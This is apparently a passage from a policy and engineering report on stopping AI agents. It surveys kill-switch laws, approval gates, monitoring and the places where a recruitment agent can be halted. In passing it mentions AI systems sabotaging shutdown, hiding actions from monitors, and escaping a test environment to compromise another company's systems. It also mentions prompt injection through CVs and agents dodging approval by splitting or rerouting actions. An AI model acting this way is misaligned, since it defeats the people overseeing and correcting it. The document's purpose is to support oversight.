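In the October 2026 version of his study, Perez surveyed 40 instruments that govern AI, including statutes, a treaty, technical standards and companies' safety frameworks. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. The requirements in the EU AI Act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a system in operation. The other four apply to a service or to someone's right to use a system.

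His counting rule is fairly generous. It includes any provision that gives someone the power to order the interruption of a system or service, or that requires someone to carry out an interruption or make one possible. An order to end a legal violation counts if the company might have to withdraw its system to comply, which is how the newer Korean act qualifies. Enacted laws that do not yet apply also count.

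Perez excludes measures against a single user, such as suspending an abusive customer's account, because the system continues to run for everyone else. He also excludes duties to report or assess, general enforcement remedies, and laws that prohibit an output. Finally, he excludes laws that regulate an older activity in which companies now use AI, such as employment-discrimination law and vehicle codes. The same reasoning would exclude the rules that require trading firms to be able to cancel their orders at once.

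The figure of seven out of 40 depends heavily on what counts as an instrument. Thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address the same problem and don't require a stop. Another 12 are international texts, technical standards or corporate frameworks, most of which have no legal force. If the chatbot laws count as one instrument and the comparison covers only national and EU measures, the result is seven out of 16. The count of three instruments that apply to a running system is more reliable, because regrouping the instruments would not raise it.

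Governments can also stop AI systems with existing laws that do not mention AI. The GDPR, which Perez's survey does not cover, allows data-protection authorities to ban the processing of personal data. Italy's authority used that power against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service in Italy for about a month. Perez does describe a US case from June 2026, when the government issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned on 1 July. Perez's survey therefore shows how little AI law provides for stopping systems, but it does not measure how often governments can stop them.

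### Powers to halt that are already law

The table covers the six binding laws in Perez's count other than the EU AI Act.

| Law | Applies from | What triggers a halt | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | 2020 | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency requests a shutdown, and the developer, provider or user must comply unless it has good cause not to |
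| Korea, Framework Act on AI, Article 40 | January 2026 | A breach of the Act, established by an investigation | The science minister orders the company to end or correct the breach |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | March 2026 | A serious incident | Developers and providers correct, suspend or recall the system, and a state agency can require them to suspend or recall it |
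| China, measures on generative AI services | August 2023 | Illegal content, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider stops generating the content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China, measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | A major security threat, or a refusal to correct violations | The provider limits or stops the service, and regulators can order it to stop |
| California, AI Transparency Act | August 2026 | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-generated content | The provider revokes the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must cease using the system |

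Korea's Article 60 comes closest to an emergency stop in the ordinary sense. It lets an agency head demand an "emergency shutdown", but the science minister can only recommend that companies build the means to carry one out. A company that never built them might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez objects instead that the power belongs to the whole of central government, with no particular body responsible for using it, and he doubts that it would work in a real emergency. The newer Korean act funds research into how to implement the shutdown function, which suggests that the question is still open. It also requires providers of high-impact AI to assign people to manage and oversee it, but that requirement does not mention a shutdown capability.

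Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national allocation of responsibility for stopping AI systems. When an incident occurs, developers and providers must take technical measures and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it promptly and help resolve it. Systems already in operation when the law took effect have a transitional period of 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months in other fields. During that period, the authority can also demand that a system be suspended if it finds a risk of serious harm, even before an incident occurs.

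The Chinese measures serve mainly to control information, as Perez notes, and their halting provisions reflect this. A provider that limits or stops a human-like service because of a major security threat must store the relevant records, a requirement that would be useful elsewhere. Perez found no other law in force that specifies what to preserve when a system stops.

None of these laws would do much about the recruitment agent's daily errors. Wrong rejections do not threaten anyone's life, and no one would notice most of them soon enough to report an incident. If the employer operated in Vietnam and the agent began rejecting every applicant, this might count as a serious incident under the law there. The employer would then have to record and report it, and the provider would have to suspend the agent.

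Most of these laws also give someone the authority to demand a stop without ensuring that the system can be stopped. Of the seven, only the EU AI Act expressly requires companies to build that capacity in advance. Perez's study of recorded incidents suggests that putting authority before capacity is the wrong priority for agents. It examined cases in which nobody stopped the system and a stop was possible in principle but missing. Legal authority was usually what was missing for AI systems in general, but for autonomous agents it was technical capacity in 30 of 35 cases. This finding should be treated with caution, because only six of the 30 were software agents (most of the rest were vehicles and robots) and the coding of autonomy was among the least reliable parts of the study. It is still a reason to check whether any new law requires a working stop mechanism as well as the authority to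 use it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create both. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the bill, which was introduced on 23 July 2026. It has no legal force unless enacted. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation.

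The bill would apply to few companies. The AI system must have needed computing power worth more than $100 million to develop. The company must offer it to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. It would also have to issue a rule within 90 days of enactment, requiring each covered company to maintain the technical capability to do four things:

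- stop inference, meaning the running of the trained model to produce outputs;
- terminate users' access to the system;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

In writing the rule, the department would have to consider graduated measures that a company might take before shutting a system down, such as slowing it, disabling one of its capabilities or moving dependent services to an older version. The department would also have to weigh the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

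The power to order a halt is separate from the duty to be able to carry one out. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Even without damage on that scale, they also include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, concealing its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

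The company would carry out the order itself. As Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the bill would not give officials direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch. The company would have to preserve the model's weights (the numerical values that make up the trained model) and its operating data, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check this by audit, inspection or other means. A company that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other breaches.

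A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to respond, and silence would count as refusal, so a system could be off for a week before anyone formally reconsidered the decision. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible where a company provokes a model to resist shutdown in a simulation, since otherwise the most careful testers would have the most incidents to report. It is unclear from the text whether the exclusion still applies when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber-security evaluation broke out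 of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI could argue that the agents were still in a structured test, and the government could reply that the environment was no longer controlled. Officials might want to give an order in this kind of event.

Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports critics' concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to that same incident. The dates do not support this very well, because the sponsor's text is dated 13 July and OpenAI did not disclose its agents' role until 21 July.

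A more serious criticism in the article comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as a target, which would produce "a sort of false baseline of safety". Any minimum standard carries that risk, which does not justify having none, but the bill does leave room for it. Officials would have to verify a shutdown after ordering one, but the bill does not require testing the capability beforehand, so a company could report for years that it maintained a kill switch and discover in an emergency that it did not work.

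The provider of the recruitment agent and the employer would almost certainly fall below the revenue threshold, but the company that supplies the underlying model might not. If that company had to shut the model down, the agent would stop too, possibly without reaching a safe state. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, its customers faced the same kind of interruption. An employer therefore needs a plan for a shutdown it did not choose and may hear about only afterwards.

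### California's call for a verified switch

California has come closer to requiring proof that a kill switch works. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to AI safety law, including on a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable models available. An independent verification organisation would keep checking that the switch was effective. The agency is to consider whether such a requirement is technically feasible and likely to work, but the order does not itself require any developer to build or test a switch.

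Ongoing verification demands much more than a single demonstration. Developers replace models, move them to new servers and connect them to new tools, and any of these changes can leave a switch that no longer stops everything it should. On a smaller scale, a stop that cuts the recruitment agent off from the employer's mail account would miss messages sent through a recruitment website that the provider connected a month later.

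The agency's recommendations appeared in November 2026. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards, and independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut down their models. The state's shutdown power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong.

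UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, before issuing an order. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect immediately, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. After each order, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its safety guidance.

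This design differs from the House bill in two useful ways. California could act on an imminent threat, whereas the secretary could issue an order only after finding that an incident had already occurred. The proposal also covers how a halt ends, which Perez found that no existing instrument does fully. A company has less reason to resist a stop if it knows when it can resume, and officials may be more willing to order a stop if they know they must lift it.

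The quality of the verification would depend on who carries it out. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Under the recommendations, the state would consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies hire them, and could revoke the licences of auditors that lacked independence or expertise. The executive order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations, so a formal system for checking kill switches is unlikely to operate before then.

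These recommendations are advisory. UA.News notes that they need legislation and that California currently has no power to shut down a model in this way. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December 2026, but any that pass would probably go to the next governor, Xavier Becerra, for signature. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". It passed the legislature in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it.

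The California laws that did pass are about reporting. SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains the same duty. Perez points out that neither law gives anyone the authority to interrupt the model, even while the reported incident continues. The November recommendations would shorten California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, so the state would at least be informed while stopping the model might still help.

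### Supervision by result

Some regulators expect a firm to know what its agents do, set limits in proportion to the risk and answer for the outcome, without prescribing a particular control. Singapore takes this approach in its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's access to tools and data, identify when a person must approve an action, and check over time that this approval still works. It also warns of automation bias.

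The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises the country's banks and insurers, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. The draft covers agents as well as simpler models. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for AI risk, and firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls such as human oversight accordingly. Such guidelines are not legally binding, but a supervisor can consider a firm's failure to follow them when it assesses the firm.

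In the United States, FINRA, the industry body that regulates securities brokers, relies on rules that predate AI agents. Its Rule 3110 requires member firms to have a system of supervision reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law, whatever technology they use. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or exceed their intended authority, and suggests that firms monitor agents' access to systems, track their actions and decide where a human should be involved. The report creates no new duties, but a broker whose agent placed unsuitable trades would still have to defend its supervision under Rule 3110.

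Several general standards also address stopping a system, but all are advisory. The risk-management framework from NIST, the American standards agency, recommends that organisations set up mechanisms and assign responsibility for deactivating a system that does not perform as intended. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 includes guidance on rolling a system back and switching features off. Perez classes both as non-binding because they let the organisation decide whether to have a stop at all. In practice, they are useful mainly as evidence, because a firm that follows a recognised standard can more easily show that its supervision was reasonable.

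This approach is less predictable for the firm, which may learn only after an accident that its controls were inadequate. Its advantage for agents is that a regulator who asks whether supervision worked can object to 24 wrong rejections a day, even if the approval screen, stop button and written procedure are all in place.

### Which of these demands a stop can meet

A stop mechanism can fully satisfy only a rule that demands the ability to halt. A single button that turns off the whole recruitment agent would provide the fourth capability in the House bill, but it would not meet the requirement to suspend one account or pattern of use. For that, the provider would need to cut off one employer or one vacancy and leave the others running. The button would meet California's proposed standard only if an independent body kept testing it.

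A stop mechanism also helps with compliance only if the law binds whoever controls it. Korea's Article 60 can bind the user of a system as well as its developer. The House bill and the California proposals would apply to the companies that develop the largest models. An employer would not need to buy a stop mechanism to comply with them, because the duty would fall on the company that supplies the model to the employer's vendor.

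Under rules on supervision, a stop mechanism is one piece of evidence among many. It helps to show that a firm could have limited the damage when an agent malfunctioned, but not that anyone would have noticed the malfunction. A regulator would also want to know how long the firm took to notice it.

A stop mechanism does not help satisfy laws that require a person to take part in the decision, and these are the laws most likely to apply to the recruitment agent today. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an employer in Germany already needs recruiters who examine applications and can change the outcome. If it automates the decisions under one of the exceptions, it needs people who can properly reconsider those that applicants contest. The employer will also need a stop mechanism from December 2027, when Article 14 of the AI Act applies to it, but adding one first would not meet its current obligations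 under Article 22.

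## Choosing between approval, monitoring and a stop

A law can impose one oversight duty on a whole system, but the right control depends on the action. The recruitment agent reads applications, ranks applicants, sends messages and books interviews. A mistaken booking can be fixed with a phone call, but a mistaken rejection can deprive someone of a job. An employer that puts the same control on both will either delay harmless work or let harmful actions through.

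### A procedure for assigning controls

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage a mistake would do. Rules then block dangerous actions outright, allow low-risk ones and send the rest to a person. The choice between an approval gate and a stop also depends on how fast the agent repeats the action, and on whether a person could tell a wrong action from a right one. A company can work through all of this in order:

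1. List every action the agent can take. Separate actions whose effects differ, even if they use the same tool, as a rejection and an acknowledgement of receipt both use email.
2. Remove the permission for any action the agent does not need.
3. Ask whether someone can undo the action, and for how long. If an error is easy to undo and does little harm in the meantime, let the agent act and monitor the results.
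4. For the other actions, estimate the harm from one error and from a long run of errors.
5. Compare the agent's speed with the time people need to notice a failure and halt it. If too much could go wrong in that time, slow the action down or hold it before it takes effect.
6. Where the harm is serious, ask whether a reviewer with the available evidence and time could recognise an error. If so, require approval. If not, approval adds a signature without a check, and the agent should not take the action unless some other control can catch the errors.

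Every action that affects the outside world also needs a stop behind it, because any other control can fail.

Much depends on how the employer divides the agent's actions into categories. If "sending email" is a single category, recruiters must either approve every acknowledgement or let every rejection go out without approval. Very fine categories take more work, because someone has to maintain the rules. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) considered writing, deleting and system-level access risky, but they also judged a request by whether they could recover from its consequences.

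*AI Agents Under EU Law* lists the typical actions of a recruitment agent, including screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews through a calendar and drafting rejections. The procedure gives the following result for the invented agent.

| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Harm from an error | Can a recruiter judge it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading applications | Nothing to undo | Small in itself | Not usefully | Access only to files for open vacancies |
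| Ranking applicants | Yes, until someone acts on the rank | Serious if a rejection follows | One rank, yes; a pattern, only across many files | Monitoring, and a way to override |
| Acknowledging receipt | No | Very small | Yes, but with little benefit | Automatic, with a rate limit |
| Sending a rejection | No | Serious | Yes, with the file and enough time | Approval gate, sending delay and stop |
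| Booking an interview | Mostly, by rebooking | Small | Yes | Automatic, with a notice and a chance to cancel |

An agent changes nothing by reading a CV, but an applicant can hide instructions in it that the agent follows later. Having a recruiter approve each file before the agent opens it would not reveal these instructions. The employer has to catch the consequences when the agent sends a message.

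A recruiter can check one applicant's rank against the file, but she needs figures for many applicants to see that the agent marks down everyone with a certain foreign diploma. Ranking therefore calls for monitoring. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing legal duties while an agent runs, proposes two controls for employment systems. The first blocks protected characteristics, such as ethnicity, from the system's inputs, and the second refers every hire, promotion and dismissal to a person. The second control does not cover rejections, which are far more common than hires.

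*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run automatically, and high-risk actions wait for approval. For actions in the middle tier, the agent notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. Interview bookings fit this tier because the candidate or the interviewer will probably spot a double booking if the recruiter misses the notice. A wrongly rejected applicant, however, usually has no way to spot the mistake.

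### How much gets through before a stop

A stop cannot prevent what the agent does before it takes effect. At a steady pace, that amount is:

actions that get through = action rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The time to halt runs from the stop command to the agent's last effect on the world. Suppose a recruiter takes ten minutes to notice that something is wrong and four minutes to decide to intervene, and the halt takes one minute. At 20 messages a minute, the agent sends 300 rejections before it stops, about six of them wrong. If it has started to reject everyone who applied for a particular job, nearly all 300 could be wrong.

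Making the halt instantaneous would prevent 20 messages, while halving the time to detect would prevent 100. A provider that advertises a fast stop button is therefore improving the smallest part of the delay in this example. After an hour, the stop prevents nothing because all 1,200 rejections have been sent. It also prevents none of the agent's ordinary errors, the 24 wrong rejections, because nobody notices them.

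The employer can also reduce the number of messages that get through by limiting how many are sent per minute or by delaying each one for a fixed time. With a delay, that number is the rate per minute multiplied by whatever part of the 15 minutes remains after the delay.

| Setting | Rejections sent before the halt | Time to send 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a minute, no hold | 300 | 1 hour |
| 20 a minute, 10-minute hold | 100 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
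| 20 a minute, 15-minute hold | 0 | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 2.5 a minute, no hold | about 38 | 8 hours |
| 2.5 a minute, 10-minute hold | about 13 | 8 hours 10 minutes |

A 15-minute hold can prevent all the harm, but only if the halt also cancels the waiting messages and someone can detect the failure while they wait. If the employer learns of failures from applicants' complaints, the hold delays those complaints by 15 minutes too, and the same 300 rejections go out. A person or an automatic check therefore has to examine the messages in the queue. A rate limit helps even when the first warning comes from outside, although slowing the agent also slows the complaints.

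The 30-second cancellation period would not work for rejections. At 20 rejections a minute, ten messages would be waiting at any moment, and a recruiter checking them all would have three seconds for each.

### What approval costs

An approval gate prevents errors before they take effect, including those that set off no alarm, but it takes a lot of staff time. If a recruiter spends two minutes on each of the 1,200 rejections proposed each day, the reviews take 40 hours a day. At 20 seconds each, they take six hours and 40 minutes, which one person could manage. Twenty seconds is enough to read a name, a rank and perhaps a summary written by the agent, but it leaves little time to open the application and form an independent view.

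*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of realistic review times. In its experiment, 80 volunteers approved or refused actions that an agent proposed in office tasks such as email and procurement. Those who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds. Those who saw the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps took 33 to 39 seconds, a pace at which 1,200 reviews would take 11 to 13 hours. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions after two practice rounds, so they had little time to tire.

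Besanson models approval requests as a queue, in which waiting times grow without limit once requests arrive as fast as people can handle them. Five recruiters who need two minutes per case would reach that point if 1,200 cases arrived over eight hours, because they can handle 2.5 cases a minute and cases would arrive at the same rate. The 40 hours of work would fill their day, with no slack for a difficult file or a break. With a sixth recruiter, his formula gives an average wait of a little over a minute. If the agent submitted the day's rejections at 20 a minute, keeping up would take more than 40 recruiters, so the employer should spread the requests out or accept a backlog.

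The usual way to reduce this burden is to review fewer actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is fully reliable for 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. When software sent this reviewer every proposed action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent 64% of the actions and reduced that share to 42%.

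The advantage of selective review in Turan's simulation follows from a rate of reviewer fatigue that he assumed and did not measure in people. The software that scored actions for risk could catch every dangerous one only by sending almost everything to the reviewer. Selective review of the recruitment agent has the same problem, because the agent's wrong rejections look like its correct ones. An employer could have recruiters review rejected applicants who were near the cut-off or had unfamiliar qualifications, but it would miss other errors. Any rejection that no recruiter reviews is also a solely automated decision, which Article 22 of the GDPR allows only under one of its exceptions.

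Grouping cases is safer when the same simple reason applies to all of them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a system that bundles related actions into one decision while keeping each one visible. Suppose 300 of the day's applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires. A recruiter can confirm the rule once and check the list for mistakes, but reviewing the other 900 cases still takes 30 hours.

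### What an approval gate needs

Reviewers cannot make good use of even two minutes if the screen shows them the wrong information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. Typically, a request showed the proposed command but not its effect on the user's files.

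Hossain and colleagues propose four principles for the screen. It should show the user's original restriction word for word and the exact action, as recorded by software independent of the agent. It should also describe the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, and link that description to evidence the reviewer can open. For a rejection, the recruiter would see the employer's criteria for the vacancy, the actual message and recipient, and a sentence such as "This ends the application because the agent found no recognised degree," with a link to the diploma. If the agent could not read the diploma, the screen should show that.

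In their experiment, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe actions with a bare prompt and 24% with a screen built on these principles. Most of the improvement came from the added information, because a plain chronological log of the same facts lowered the figure to 33%, and the difference between the log and the screen could be due to chance. An employer can therefore be fairly confident that recruiters need the file and the criteria, but less confident about which layout is best.

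The recruiter also needs more choices than yes and no. She may want to correct the message, ask for a missing document or move the applicant to another vacancy. If she changes the action, Besanson's design runs all the checks again before the revised action goes ahead. A refusal has to cover the outcome as well as the tool call, or the agent could respond to a blocked email by sending the rejection through the recruitment website.

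#### When nobody answers

Every approval gate needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. In Besanson's worked example for Article 14, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system refuses it if the manager hasn't decided by then. He argues that allowing the action after a timeout would remove the gate whenever reviewers are overloaded. If all the recruiters were in a meeting for an afternoon, a gate that allowed unanswered requests would let through about 600 rejections that nobody had read.

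For the recruitment agent, refusal should keep the applicant in the process and return the request to the queue, although this delays the answer. Refusing by default is less clearly right where inaction does damage, such as when an agent asks to disconnect a computer that is spreading a virus. The provider has to choose the default separately for each action, according to which mistake is easier to repair. Interview bookings need no approval here, but a timeout on one would cause trouble if it let a candidate's only available slot lapse.

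An agent can keep working while it waits for a person to approve a rejection. It can queue the request, save the information it needs to resume, and go on to the next applicant. Only steps that depend on the answer have to wait, such as marking the applicant as rejected in the database. An agent that takes those steps early has in effect bypassed the approval requirement. The software should check the facts again before it sends an approved message, because the applicant may have withdrawn or supplied a missing certificate in the meantime. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends that evaluations measure what an agent does while it waits for a person to take over.

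#### Splitting an action into small steps

An approval threshold is easy to bypass, by accident or on purpose. Two purchase orders of €30,000 would each pass a €50,000 limit. If the recruitment agent needed approval only for batches of more than 50 rejections, it could send all 1,200 rejections in 24 batches of 50. The limit should apply to the total for each vacancy and each day, across every channel.

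Totals do not solve the problem when the steps are of different kinds. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary figures to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and then asks to send the file. Both the recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks acceptable unless the reviewer knows what went into the file. A recruitment agent might archive an application, which sounds routine, and so trigger an automatic rejection from the employer's software. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that controls must therefore evaluate the whole sequence of steps leading up to a request.

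Software that traces where each file came from can do part of this work. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, it detected 89% of violations, and blocking the actions it flagged reduced one agent's completed violations from 43% to 5%. Volunteers did less well when a violation depended on several linked steps, approving seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the log or the improved screen.

### Whether every action needs approval

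The Act does not require a person to approve every action, and the Spanish guidance does not call for it, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to disregard or override an output "in any particular situation", and a company with a record of approval for each action can show that someone had that choice every time. Approving everything also avoids arguments about which actions are harmful enough to need approval.

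In the recruitment example, 1,200 rejections a day require at least 1,200 readings and 1,200 rankings. Approving every action would therefore mean at least 3,600 approvals a day, which would take 20 hours at 20 seconds each. Two thirds of that time would go to readings and rankings, which harm nobody unless a rejection follows. The employer would protect applicants better by spending those hours on the rejections.

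Critics of universal approval say that it meets the letter of an oversight rule but defeats its purpose. Kaptein and colleagues call it unscalable and warn that reviewers who must absorb a lot of context under time pressure may only rubber-stamp requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than the company's policy states. Anthropic and Perplexity, in responses cited by the Singapore Consensus, also describe approval fatigue as a central weakness. Both companies sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions, but the incident reports about damaged files are consistent with their view.

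This criticism applies fully to one recruiter who clears 1,200 rejections in under seven hours, but much less to six recruiters who spend two minutes on each rejection. The problem comes from the number of approvals and the time available for them, and the employer controls both.

The best-known official statement on the subject is *Agents of change*, a speech that Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) gave at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", that the existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, and that more sophisticated governance might be necessary. Seers (2026) of Reuters described the speech as a potential change of approach for the Bank, which had for years considered existing frameworks sufficient.

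Breeden was discussing agents that trade and make payments, which are often used for their speed. She also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. Her statement is not guidance on the EU AI Act, and it concerns approval of every action. An employer could cite it to justify letting the agent read files and book interviews without approval, but it does not support rejecting candidates without review, since a rejection can wait a day and still serve its purpose.

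### Setting the limits beforehand

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people do much of the oversight work before the agent runs. It argues that approving each action destroys the autonomy that makes an agent useful, while reviewing overall results comes too late for harm that builds up gradually. Instead, the person responsible would write a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a person. The agent would work within this agenda, and afterwards the person would examine what it did and revise the agenda for the next run.

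Their main example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students who need supervision, a pattern that no single refusal reveals. The recruitment agent's treatment of a foreign diploma is the same kind of failure. An agenda could address it by listing the qualifications that count as equivalent and requiring a recruiter to decide on any others.

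The weakness of anticipatory oversight is that someone must foresee the problem or find it afterwards. If the employer inspects results once a week, the agent will have wrongly rejected about 120 applicants by then, assuming a five-day working week. Revising the agenda helps future applicants but does not reinstate those 120. Baum and colleagues accept part of this point, since they present anticipatory oversight as a complement to intervention while the agent runs. They also warn that written agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control.

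They argue that their approach is compatible with Article 14(4), and match its elements to the abilities to monitor a system, interpret its output, override it and interrupt it. They match no element to awareness of automation bias. The match with overriding is also weak, because the Act refers to a decision in a particular situation, whereas an agenda sets general rules. Their account of responsibility assumes that one person directs the agent, and they say it does not yet extend to institutions, which include most employers.

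The proposal is most useful for deciding what the agent may do without asking. For the recruitment agent, the agenda would permit reading, ranking and booking, forbid any rejection without approval, and require it to hand a vacancy to a recruiter if the share of rejections rose sharply. Baum and colleagues also conclude that a company should postpone using the agent if it cannot meet the conditions for effective oversight. An employer with only two recruiters could take the less drastic step of limiting the agent to somewhat fewer than 480 proposed rejections a day, the most they can review in eight hours at two minutes per case.

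## Building a stop that reaches all of an agent's activity

A language model, the program that runs it, a mail server and several other services each do part of the recruitment agent's work, usually on machines that belong to different companies. Halting one of them can leave the others running, so an ordinary off switch that would be enough for one program on one computer may not stop the agent.

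Suppose the provider runs the agent's program on a rented cloud server and uses a language model from a third company. The agent sends rejections through the employer's mail account, which queues outgoing messages. It has also started a second agent to check diplomas and has set a calendar service to email interview reminders every evening.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six interruption sites, meaning places where someone can apply a halt. The table applies them to this agent.

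| Interruption site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there ends | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | New output, and so new decisions | Requests the model has already issued |
| The interfaces to tools and services | The deployer | Use of that tool | Other tools, which the program may try instead |
| The server that runs the agent's program | The deployer or the cloud operator | The program on that machine | Copies started elsewhere, the diploma agent and the evening reminders |
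| The servers that run the model | The model's developer | The model's answers to requests | The program and any tool calls under way |
| The computing hardware under the model | The chip maker or a regulator | Computation on those processors | The program and all outside services |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Everything on the equipment that loses power | Everything elsewhere |

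Only the model's developer can stop the model itself. The provider can get much the same result for its own agent by cancelling the key its program uses to call the model. If all the provider's customers share one key, this stops the agent for all of them, so the provider should use a separate key for each. Turning off the model's servers affects everyone who uses them, and it may still not stop this agent, since some programs switch to a backup model when the usual one is unavailable.

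Stopping an agent at its tool interfaces acts closest to the harm, but the agent may find another way to do the same thing. If the employer closes the mail account, the agent may retry or post the same rejections through a recruitment website. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular favours sending an agent's tool calls through a gateway, where software can inspect them. A gateway also lets the employer block every channel in one place, provided the agent has no other route to the outside.

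Cloud platforms often restart a program that ends unexpectedly, so a halt that shuts down the program's server must also switch off automatic restart. Even then, it does not stop the diploma agent if that agent runs on another machine, or the reminders, which the calendar service sends by itself.

Neither the employer nor the provider is likely to control the hardware. Export controls determine who can acquire advanced chips but don't affect what buyers run on them. Researchers have proposed processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their permission. According to IT Brew, Nvidia launched a product called Sentry in September 2026 that aims to monitor agents at the hardware level and quarantine those that exceed their limits. Cutting the power is a poor choice for most software agents because it stops only local equipment and may corrupt the logs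 of what the agent did.

The practical stop for the recruitment agent acts on the tool interfaces, the program's server and the key to the model. The employer controls the mail account, and the provider controls the server and the key, so neither can stop the agent completely alone. Perez found no law that provides for a halt at several sites at once, and no law in force that covers a halt at the servers, the hardware or the power supply. The contract between employer and provider has to specify who acts at each site and how quickly.

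### Closing what the agent has started

Much of the remaining work sits in systems that no longer need the agent. Once the mail server has accepted a message, it will deliver it even if someone has deleted the agent entirely. A stop for the recruitment agent should therefore trigger a sequence:

1. Block every outgoing call at the gateway, so that the agent can do nothing new.
2. Freeze the mail queue.
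3. Revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give it access), along with those of the diploma agent.
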